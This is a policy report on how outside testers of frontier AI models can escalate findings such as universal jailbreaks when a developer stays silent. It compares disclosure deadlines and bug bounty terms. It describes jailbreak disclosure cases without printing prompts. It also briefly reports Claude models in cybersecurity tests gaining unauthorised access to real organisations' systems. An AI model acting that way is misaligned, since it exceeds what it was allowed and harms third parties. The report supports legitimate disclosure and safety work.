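# How external model testers should escalate dangerous findings when the developer is unresponsive

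## Who tests models from outside, and what it means for a developer not to respond

Developers and people outside those companies both test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, before and after release. Some external testers find that a model will help with a weapon or a cyberattack, or that it behaves dangerously by itself, and they usually tell the developer first. There is no settled practice for what to do if the developer does not respond or act.

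In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, emailed the address that xAI (now SpaceXAI) gives for reporting problems with its models. He had found a prompt that made a model answer harmful questions in detail, and he included screenshots of the answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. When *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) described the episode in August 2026, he had received only an automated reply.

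Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and it is universal if it works across many harmful requests. A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse, or a separate filter that checks questions and answers and blocks some of them. Escalation means taking a finding beyond the developer's first point of contact, whether to someone more senior, to an outside body or to the public.

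A tester who gets no reply can't tell whether the developer never opened the report or used it without saying so. In later tests, Barton-Cooper found the company's models much more resistant to his prompt, but he could not establish whether his email had anything to do with it.

### The testers and what they have promised

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel classify evaluations by the evaluator's relationship to the developer. In-house work is first-party, contracted research is second-party, and research with no contractual relationship is third-party, with grey areas throughout. Escalation requires slightly finer categories, because whom testers may tell depends largely on the agreements they have signed.

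An independent researcher has agreed only to the ordinary terms of use and has the same access as any customer. Such a researcher is freer to publish than any other tester, having made no promise of secrecy, but the terms of use can restrict the testing itself. Longpre and Appel point out that they may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that just asking a model for harmful output breaks most developers' usage policies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) described researchers who feared they would lose their accounts or face legal reprisals for testing a model or publishing the results. It proposed a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to punish people who test in good faith within stated rules.

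A bounty participant has applied to a developer's reward programme, been admitted and accepted its terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that reward people for finding jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants get a reporting channel that someone is paid to read and a chance of a reward. They usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing specified information. If they break it, they risk a claim for breach of contract and the loss of the reward.

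Contracted evaluators are organisations that test a model under an agreement with its developer, often before release. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Under these terms, METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, and could query a "railfree" version, presumably one with the usual restrictions off. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such work as a way to validate the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. A contracted evaluator has little reason to fear losing its user account, but it does have reason to fear that the developer will not invite it back, even if the developer never threatens this.

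An embedded evaluator is a contracted evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. Embedded evaluators therefore learn the most of any external tester and have the most to negotiate with the developer.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships, and its June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having "no company involvement". For the Chinese models, METR was in the position of an independent researcher. Testers who work with developers can also have trouble getting them to act on findings. FAR.AI, a non-profit headed by Barton-Cooper's co-author Adam Gleave, tests models before release for many frontier developers. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its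 findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act.

### What counts as a dangerous finding

A dangerous finding is evidence that a model, or a way around its safeguards, could contribute to severe harm. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak is the familiar kind, in which someone has got past an existing safeguard.

A dangerous capability found before release differs from a failed safeguard because there is no flaw to patch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If an evaluator with that access found that an unreleased model could carry out a serious cyberattack from start to finish, the developer could either hold the model back or build protections before releasing it. The only outsiders who knew about the problem would be people under contract.

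Another kind of finding is harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes Claude models that reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these incidents in its own review of test transcripts, but an external tester with the same transcripts could have found them too.

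The differences affect how useful a private warning is. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the non-profit evaluator adopted in August 2026, reserves the term "security vulnerability" for a reproducible flaw that meets three conditions. The flaw must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable; it must be able to give malicious actors meaningful help towards concrete, near-term harm; and it must have a specific, feasible technical fix. Universal jailbreaks generally qualify. Most behavioural flaws, including deception and manipulation, do not, and Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing those. The reasoning is that secrecy helps only if it gives someone time to fix the flaw. A dangerous capability fits this definition awkwardly, because it may meet the first two conditions but have no specific fix.

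### Four ways of not responding

Complaints about unresponsive companies predate frontier AI. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites earlier research on people who hunt for software flaws, which consistently found slow replies, disputes over severity and limited feedback. The most practical advice also comes from software. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has taken in reports of software flaws and passed them to the affected companies since 1988, and it gives different advice for different failures.

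Silence is the plainest form of non-response. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives a test for when a company that was in contact has stopped responding. The reporter must have tried repeatedly and heard nothing for at least two weeks. An agreed publication date must also have passed or, if there was none, six weeks must have gone by since the company's last reply. Apart from form letters, Barton-Cooper never received a reply from which to count the six weeks, so his case is closer to CERT/CC's entry for reporters who cannot engage a company at all.

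In such a case the tester has no sign that a competent person has read the report, so the sensible next step is to try to reach the developer another way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have needed personal contacts on the right teams to get attention, which most researchers do not have. CERT/CC suggests either asking a coordinator (a body that receives reports and passes them to every affected developer) to keep trying or publishing alone. Piao and colleagues found that 96 of the 264 AI vendors they looked at had no mechanism for reporting flaws. Longpre and Appel consider a bare email address not much better, because it gives the tester no way to report anonymously and follow the case through to a repair. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a tool for sending one report to many recipients, describes flaw reporting for AI as decades behind flaw reporting for software. A developer may also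 have a legal reason not to acknowledge a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of known risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. They offer this as a possible motive, and nothing in the xAI case establishes it.

When severity is disputed, the developer has replied that the finding does not matter much or is not the sort of thing it handles. Michael Fire and Lior Rokach, researchers at Ben-Gurion University, warned leading developers of a universal jailbreak. According to Futurism, some never replied and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes. Google does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", a claim that Barton-Cooper and Gleave contest.

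When a tester and a developer disagree about how serious a finding is, a second opinion might settle the matter, but more emails will not. Developers grade findings themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and they have a reason to grade low because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack. But the developer may also be right, since fluent instructions for making a weapon can be useless in a laboratory, and a tester who is not a chemist may not notice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want published criteria that a specialist could apply, with an appeal to an independent expert. Better evidence also helps, and the standard report form that Longpre and Appel propose includes how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. If the developer has had a chance to review the report and still declines to act, CERT/CC considers the reporter's implied obligation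 to keep coordinating to have ended.

When a developer acknowledges a finding but doesn't fix it, the tester has to work out whether the delay has a good reason. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (May 2026) reported that the security company LayerX had told Anthropic about a loophole in Claude weeks earlier, and that it was still open. Closing it might have stopped attackers from using Claude against a network, but it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to defend one. A tester should ask the developer for the reason for the delay and a date for the fix. CERT/CC favours giving more time to a company that cooperates and explains itself, but says that nobody need wait indefinitely for one that makes no progress.

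The tester should also retry the attack after any announced repair. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an item on a Greek technology site, relays one researcher's complaint that Anthropic had marked a jailbreak "resolved", that the same prompts still worked months later, and that the company did not answer his messages. This is only his account and is weak evidence about Anthropic, but it illustrates how a flaw can remain after a case is marked resolved.

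Finally, a developer may fix the flaw but forbid the tester from ever discussing it, as it can under bounty terms that cover even resolved jailbreaks. The dispute is then about a contract, but it still matters to public safety because flaws often transfer between similar systems, as Longpre and Appel stress, and one company's fix doesn't protect the others. The tester's next step is to seek written consent, either to publish a summary without the working prompt or to warn other affected developers, and to take legal advice before going further. CERT/CC reminds companies that an embargo, a period in which those who know of a flaw agree not to publish it, is a courtesy from the reporter unless a binding agreement requires it. An independent researcher can withdraw that courtesy, but someone who has signed an NDA would risk a breach by doing so.

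### What an escalation route has to achieve

A good escalation route protects the tester from lawsuits, lost accounts and lost work. It keeps the developer from burying the finding, so the people who could act on it hear about it. It also avoids spreading hazardous detail, the part of a finding that would help someone cause harm, such as the working prompt or the model's output.

These aims can conflict. For example, after a developer fixes a jailbreak that a bounty participant found, she may discover that it also works on a competitor's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think current NDAs leave it unclear whether she may tell the competitor. Telling them may put her in breach, but keeping quiet leaves the second model open to attack. Posting the prompt anonymously would probably protect her and would certainly alert the competitor, but it would also make the jailbreak available to anyone who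 wanted to use it.

Transluce mostly resolves such conflicts in favour of caution. It publishes by default, but may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which can't be recalled once released. It also accepts that a binding NDA may prevent it from following its policy, in which case it commits to following the policy's spirit.

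Testers and developers have four main answers to an unresponsive developer. The first, which software researchers know best, is to tell the developer privately and publish after a deadline, whether or not a fix exists. The second is to keep the finding inside the developer's own programme and accept its control over publication in return for a working channel and perhaps a reward. The third, proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, is to give findings to an independent coordinator that alerts affected developers and government bodies together. However, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre acknowledged in July 2026 that their own routing system still reached only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). The fourth is to write escalation rights into the contract before testing starts, while the evaluator can still refuse to sign.

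## Telling the developer first and publishing after a deadline

Software security researchers have dealt with unresponsive companies for decades. They warn the company privately and publish later, which they call coordinated disclosure. The two sides may agree on the terms, or the researcher may announce them, usually with a deadline after which the researcher will publish regardless.

The case for using deadlines with AI developers is that they give developers a reason to respond. A developer loses little by ignoring a tester who can only send more emails. If the tester has set a publication date, the developer knows that its customers and competitors will then learn about the flaw and how long the company left it unfixed. The tester doesn't need a friend inside the company or anyone's permission, and doesn't have to work out why nothing has happened, because the date is the same whether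 the developer is overworked, disagrees about severity or hopes the problem will go away. CERT/CC observes that hard-to-reach companies often become easier to reach after someone has published a flaw or two without their involvement.

This approach assumes that the tester is free to publish, but most bounty participants and contracted evaluators are not. It also assumes that publishing does less harm than waiting, which software researchers debated for years before settling on deadlines.

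### From full disclosure to 45 days

In the 1990s, one camp favoured full disclosure, which meant publishing everything about a flaw as soon as someone found it, often with working attack code. The other camp kept quiet until the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) had a fix. CERT/CC belonged to the second camp (Luening, 2000) until October 2000, when it announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). It would still not publish attack code. A ZDNet article (2000) suggested that the change might end a fight that had "inflamed the security community for more than a decade".

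Some critics thought 45 days was too long. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that waiting "plays into the hands of the bad guys", who don't need 45 days. He conceded that CERT/CC could not satisfy both sides.

CERT/CC still uses a default deadline of 45 days, and explains why in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. A shorter period would not help, because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. Permanent secrecy would fail too, because finders who see no responsible route to publication often publish by themselves to force the vendor to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the same behaviour in AI, where many people who find jailbreaks post them on X rather than sign an NDA.

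### Project Zero's 90 days

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. For more than a decade before the team existed, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team therefore gave every vendor the same 90 days before publication, and it reports that vendors now fix nearly all its findings in time.

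Project Zero has changed the rule several times. In February 2015 it added a 14-day grace period, after drawing complaints for publishing unfixed flaws in Apple and Microsoft products (MacRumors, *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015). In 2020 it tried waiting the full 90 days even when a fix came early, which ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* linked to a wish for more thorough patches. The current rule dates from 2021, when Project Zero announced a separate period for users to install the patch (Willis, 2021). Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor that ships a fix on day 47 has until day 77 before the details are published. If a vendor ships nothing and has no fix due within the grace period, Project Zero publishes the details on day 90.

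In its latest change, made in July 2025, Project Zero began announcing publicly, within about a week of each report, who received it, which product it concerns and when the 90 days end, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that a chipmaker may finish a fix long before the phone makers who use its chips pass it on, and that phone makers who see an early notice know to ask for the fix.

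CERT/CC gives the opposite advice in *Disclosure Timing*. It says "Don't tease", because a skilled person who knows which feature of a product has a flaw can often find it. The disagreement is partly about how specific the hint is, since Project Zero names a product and CERT/CC is worried about hints at a particular feature. Early notice looks fairly safe for jailbreaks, because anyone who wants to misuse a frontier model already assumes that universal jailbreaks exist, and hearing that one developer has received a report of one would barely help them find it.

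Publishing the full details of an unfixed flaw is riskier. Project Zero argues that doing so after its deadline barely helps attackers, because each report typically covers one part of a longer exploit chain, and anyone able to build the rest could usually have found another way in. This argument applies less well to a universal jailbreak, because the prompt may be the entire attack and may take no skill to use. A tester who adopts a similar deadline therefore shouldn't assume that they must publish the prompt when they announce the flaw.

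### Deadlines when AI finds the flaws

AI now finds software flaws faster than people can repair them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws that its models had found in open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and patched 629, about 12% of those reported. Some of the reports were only days old, but Anthropic has evidently dealt with unresponsive maintainers.

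Anthropic and OpenAI have responded in opposite ways to the growing number of bugs found by AI models. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces a 90-day deadline with 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the disclosure period open-ended because OpenAI expects its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which may take longer to fix.

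Project Zero has always justified deadlines by the chance that an attacker will find the same flaw independently. Better tools raise that chance, which favours a shorter deadline. But a volunteer who maintains a small project can't repair dozens of flaws in a month. Anthropic tries to allow for this by agreeing a pace with maintainers before it sends large batches of reports.

A deadline also loses its force if the finder lets it pass. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day limit undisclosed, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. Anthropic's November page does publish details of findings whose disclosure window has closed. A lone tester with one finding has an easier job, but should still name only a date they intend to keep.

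### The procedure, step by step

A tester first needs proof that the report arrived, and should keep the message and any automatic acknowledgement. Project Zero writes to the vendor's official security contact and states its terms in the first message, including "This bug is subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline." Stating the deadline at the start is better because a date that first appears after weeks of silence can look like retaliation.

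The tester can also prove what the report contained without making it public. Anthropic does this for its software findings by publishing a hash, a short string computed from the text. Nobody can work back from the hash to the text, but anyone who has the text can recompute the hash and check that it matches. An AI tester could post the hash of a jailbreak report on the day it sends the report. If the developer later claimed that the report was vague or late, the tester could show the original to an expert or a regulator, who could check it against the hash.

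The deadline should run from the tester's first attempt to contact the developer. CERT/CC typically counts its 45 days from that date, so a vendor can't delay publication by ignoring messages.

The tester's next step is to send reminders. CERT/CC recommends giving a silent vendor the benefit of the doubt, because its attention has often shifted elsewhere. Its guide *Somebody Stops Replying* describes how Ammar Askar published a flaw in 2015 that let him crash servers for the game Minecraft. He had twice asked the game's developer, Mojang, for news and, hearing nothing, concluded that it had done nothing. Mojang had in fact attempted a fix but had not tested it against his demonstration, which still worked. Askar wrote afterwards that he should probably have sent a final warning. CERT/CC now advises sending a silent vendor a copy of the planned publication a few days ahead. AI testers have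 even more reason to do so, because a developer can change a safeguard on its own servers without telling anyone.

If the reminders fail, the tester tries a coordinator or another contact at the developer. CERT/CC, one such coordinator, typically responds to requests within 24 to 48 hours, though it may decline a case. If a company has a history of threatening people who send it reports, CERT/CC suggests having a coordinator pass the report on without the reporter's name. Google's Project Zero normally doesn't share reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. But a company is unlikely to overlook an email from Google, an advantage most independent researchers don't have.

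Project Zero grants its 14-day extension only if the vendor commits to shipping a fix within that time. It has gone further in just 10 of 2,103 cases, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which stayed under embargo for 216 days. Given this record, it seems sensible to extend the deadline for a model flaw only if the developer commits to a specific repair by a specific date, and not for a general assurance that the team is looking into it. The extra 30 days after a fix, however, serve little purpose when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because users have nothing to install.

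Disclosure deadlines shorten when attacks are already under way. Project Zero allows seven days once it has evidence that someone is exploiting a flaw, and CERT/CC considers an embargo moot at that point. An early warning lets software users switch off a feature or watch for intruders. The people a jailbroken model is likely to harm are mostly not its users and can't protect themselves that way, so the tester accomplishes more by alerting the developer again, along with any authority that could act, than by publishing how the attack works.

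When a vendor says it will not fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes immediately, reasoning that a vendor that doesn't consider the flaw a security problem has no claim to secrecy. Project Zero found that vendors assessed its reports much more carefully as a result. If an AI developer calls jailbreaks out of scope, publishing one immediately would be fair to the developer. It could still be reckless towards everyone else, because the developer's classification doesn't affect whether the instructions the model produces work.

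When a vendor never replies, CERT/CC offers a choice between going to a coordinator and publishing alone. The international standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, adds little. Its requirements and recommendations are for vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure", as its scope section states (ISO, 2018). Fluid Attacks, a security company, summarises the coordinator's role in the standard as stepping in when communication between the two sides requires it. A tester can cite ISO/IEC 29147 as an example of good practice, but it doesn't bind a developer that has never adopted it.

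### What AI companies allow themselves and others

AI companies also find flaws in other people's software, and their disclosure policies show what they consider reasonable when a recipient doesn't answer. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits to no strict timeline, and OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing. But it may publish without consent if the vendor is unreachable, is unresponsive or has not acted diligently, or if the two sides differ materially over severity. It can also report the flaw to public bodies such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It generally does not take part in other companies' bug bounties, so it avoids being bound by their confidentiality terms.

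Anthropic's terms are more exact than OpenAI's: if a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to go to an outside coordinator, and it then publishes when the ordinary deadline expires. It is more accommodating than OpenAI about severity, generally accepting the maintainer's view unless it has credible evidence of attacks. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, has similar terms in its *Responsible disclosure policy*. It gives vendors 60 days, but if a vendor does not acknowledge the report within 15 days, HiddenLayer treats it as non-responsive and publishes after 45 days.

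| Finder | Ordinary deadline | If the vendor never replies | If attacks have begun | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Publishes at 45 days | Can publish at once | By negotiation |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | Publishes at 90 days | 7 days | 14 days |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | 30 or 45 days, by severity | Coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | 7 days | 14 days |
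| OpenAI | None | May publish | May publish | No fixed period to extend |
| HiddenLayer | 60 days | Publishes at 45 days | May shorten the period | 30 days |

People who report flaws to OpenAI and Anthropic have less freedom to publish. In 2023, the rules of OpenAI's first bounty programme required participants to keep details confidential until the company authorised their release (Fortune, 2023). In a policy published in November 2025, OpenAI (2025) asks outside reporters not to share a flaw while the company works on it, and promises to agree a timeline once a fix is in place. The policy sets no deadline for finishing that work.

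In the bug bounty terms it posted in May 2026, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing. The terms set no time limit for that confirmation, so a researcher who followed them could not publish after a deadline if Anthropic stayed silent, as Anthropic does when a maintainer doesn't respond. Researchers are still free to report similar flaws to other organisations.

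The companies have some grounds for treating flaws they report differently from flaws reported to them. They receive many poor reports, and a stranger may misjudge a flaw that an experienced security team would understand. These problems justify a longer wait before publication, but not an unlimited one. HiddenLayer also asks more of others than of itself, requiring people who report flaws to it to give at least 90 days' written notice before telling anyone else. After that, they can publish without its consent, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic allows.

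A dated notice may also conflict with the legal protection that developers offer. Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow its terms, provided that their reports are "unconditional" and contain no threats. OpenAI also uses the word "unconditional" for reports of security incidents. A notice like Project Zero's contains no demands and would apply to any vendor, so it is hard to describe as a threat, but Anthropic reserves the right to decide who has acted in good faith. A tester would do well to present the date as a standing policy and not mention money in the same message.

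These terms cover ordinary software flaws, and both companies exclude jailbreaks from them. Anthropic directs jailbreak reports to an email address, and OpenAI handles them through periodic private bounty campaigns. The main exception is a channel Anthropic opened in 2026 for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone may submit to it without an NDA and may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. No such channel exists for jailbreaks involving chemical or biological weapons.

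### The proposal to adapt the norm to AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest plan for applying these practices to AI. It is a position paper whose 34 authors include lawyers, security specialists and machine learning researchers. The paper asks testers to follow stated rules of engagement and submit a standard flaw report. According to Longpre and Appel, the report identifies the system, gives the times of the tests, explains how to reproduce the flaw and lists the policies that the output breaks. This would help particularly with unresponsive developers, because a complete report makes it harder for a company to say that it couldn't tell what the tester meant.

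They ask more of developers. Each developer would run a disclosure programme that covers safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and would therefore accept reports of jailbreaks, which most programmes now turn away. It would also offer testers a safe harbour, which they would lose only if there was evidence that they had broken the developer's published rules. According to Johnson, a co-author, the paper also urges governments to favour systems open to third-party evaluation when they buy AI.

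Longpre and colleagues differ from Project Zero on who should set the deadline. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route reports to everyone affected, set the period before sensitive flaws become public and help handle requests for more time. This suits flaws that affect several developers' models, because the finder would otherwise have to negotiate with each company. Researchers would also no longer have to judge alone when a weapons-related finding is safe to mention. But the centre doesn't exist yet, so for now a tester whose emails go unanswered has to set the publication date.

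### The xAI report, with dates

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the report went to xAI in October 2025 but don't give the day. This section assumes that Barton-Cooper sent it on 31 October, the latest possible date, which gives the company the most time to respond. The automated reply shows that the message reached a working address, so the disclosure period starts that day.

Under the 15-day rule that Anthropic and HiddenLayer apply to others, xAI would have counted as non-responsive on 15 November, and the report would have gone to a coordinator. By then, a tester following CERT/CC's advice would also have sent at least one reminder and looked for another contact. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would have passed on 15 December, and Project Zero's 90-day deadline on 29 January 2026. If xAI had promised in January to fix the problem within two weeks, Project Zero's grace period would have lasted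 until 12 February, with publication on 28 February. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay appeared on 3 August, at least 276 days after the report and more than three times Project Zero's limit.

A severe finding makes it harder to choose a publication date. *Disclosure Timing* lists a vendor's failure to respond among the reasons to publish early, and severe impact among the reasons to hold back. Both apply when a company doesn't answer a report of a universal jailbreak that yields instructions for a chemical weapon. Testers can resolve this conflict by keeping the date but limiting what they publish. On 29 January, Barton-Cooper could have announced that xAI had received a report of a universal jailbreak in October and had sent only an automated reply. He could also have posted a hash of the report while keeping the prompt private.

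His later finding that the models had become more resistant would have made little difference, because Project Zero counts its extra 30 days from the release of a patch, and xAI never told him that it had released one. He and Gleave eventually published the company's name, the month and the kind of answer the model gave, but not the prompt. Except for the description of the answers, this was close to what Project Zero now announces within a week of sending a report.

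## Keeping findings inside the developer's own programme

A tester who joins OpenAI's or Anthropic's jailbreak bounty programme usually gives up the right to decide when to publish their findings. Both companies have good reasons to keep at least some findings private.

### The developers' case

Publishing a working jailbreak for weapons questions is dangerous because anyone can use the prompt until the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want OpenAI and Anthropic to loosen their terms, agree that posting such a prompt on social media isn't safe. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

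The developer may also have no quick fix. A software company can often correct one faulty piece of code, but a jailbreak may exploit the way a model responds to language in general. TechTarget reported that OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its first bounty programme in 2023 because they are "not individual, discrete bugs". According to Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026), Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims instead to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch attackers before they use one at scale. If a developer can't block a jailbreak within 90 days, publishing the prompt then would mostly help attackers.

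A third argument is that the developer can judge a jailbreak better because it sees the whole system, while an outside tester sees only whether the model answered. Anthropic screens requests and answers with classifiers, which are separate AI filters, and its report on the safeguards for its more dangerous models also lists offline monitoring, access controls and rapid response. If a jailbreak takes hundreds of attempts, Anthropic might close the attacker's account before the model produces anything useful. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks, which usually take many exchanges with the model, than for weapons recipes, where one complete answer could do the damage before anyone reviews the logs.

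Bounties can also give testers early access, so they can find a flaw before the public can use it. In 2024, Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard, and its 2025 successor offered up to $25,000.

Finally, bounties pay people who might otherwise sell what they find. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) describes them as an incentive to report flaws instead of exploiting them, and Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher with no well-paid legitimate channel might turn to the black market. But the current programmes are poorly designed for such people. The weapons bounties pay well but admit only approved applicants, and someone tempted to sell a jailbreak is unlikely to give OpenAI their name and affiliation. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks accepts reports from anyone but pays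 nothing.

Anthropic says that restricting admission to invited participants lets it give timely feedback on submissions. Open programmes, meanwhile, are struggling. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes how Google froze its bounty for open-source software while technology companies complained of large numbers of poorly researched, AI-generated reports.

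### The terms, programme by programme

In July 2026, OpenAI made its biological bounty a continuous private programme, doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, and began accepting applications on a rolling basis (OpenAI, 2026). Successful applicants must sign an NDA. The announcement doesn't specify what the NDA covers, but under the April terms, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), it covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Those terms required participants to find one prompt that made the model answer five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Only the first to succeed would earn the full reward, but the NDA bound every participant. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) used ten questions on biology and chemistry. With chemistry no longer included, a tester whose jailbreak works only for chemical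 weapons seems to have no OpenAI bounty to enter.

Anthropic's weapons bounty covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It runs through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes, and experienced testers can apply for an invitation (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Participants may not disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without express consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find that neither company's NDA clearly permits telling a government or another developer. People who find universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or other public sites can report them to Anthropic separately from the bounty.

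OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March. The programme is open to the public but excludes jailbreaks. It mainly covers flaws in AI agents, such as those that let an attacker plant text that makes someone's agent leak their data. The attack must work at least half the time. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A tester could argue that a weapons jailbreak qualifies, but the argument would be awkward because most victims would not be users and OpenAI has already said that safety issues aren't discrete bugs.

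Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 has the most generous terms. It requires no NDA and explicitly lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast with the weapons bounty to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government suspended access to Fable 5.

Google runs a reward programme for AI flaws, with payments of up to $30,000, but excludes jailbreaks from it. According to SecurityWeek, Google does not consider such a programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google also says that repairs take long-term work by people from several disciplines. This is partly persuasive, because a bounty suits a flaw that one team can confirm, price and close, and some jailbreaks may require retraining the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that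 defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google has mostly given reasons not to pay for jailbreaks, and it could have someone read the reports without paying for them.

Google asks people to report jailbreaks through feedback tools in the product, as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* notes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A separate form for legal complaints warns that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither lets a tester explain how the jailbreak works, which an engineer would need to know to block it.

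Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. SpaceXAI's bounty page directs model issues to the safety email address that Barton-Cooper used.

| Programme | Scope | Who can take part | NDA | Publishing after a fix | Telling other developers or governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | Approved applicants | Yes | NDA covers all findings | No clear permission |
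| Anthropic weapons bounty | Universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Invited testers | Yes | Only with express consent | No clear permission |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Agent, account and proprietary-information flaws; jailbreaks excluded | The public | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic Fable 5 programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No | Yes, with coordinated timing | Developers yes; governments not mentioned |
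| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | Security flaws; jailbreaks excluded | Nobody, for jailbreaks | None for jailbreaks | No programme rule | No programme rule |

None of the companies advertises a reply time for jailbreak reports or a way to appeal a rejected one. But Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of ordinary security flaws within three business days, and OpenAI aims to do the same.

OpenAI raised its rewards for software flaws in November 2026, but its terms for jailbreaks appear not to have changed between August and early December. An exceptional critical software finding can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak.

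### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic has published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic wants companies and governments to discuss a jailbreak's risks in the same terms. The levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and each represents several times the danger of the level below.

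The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

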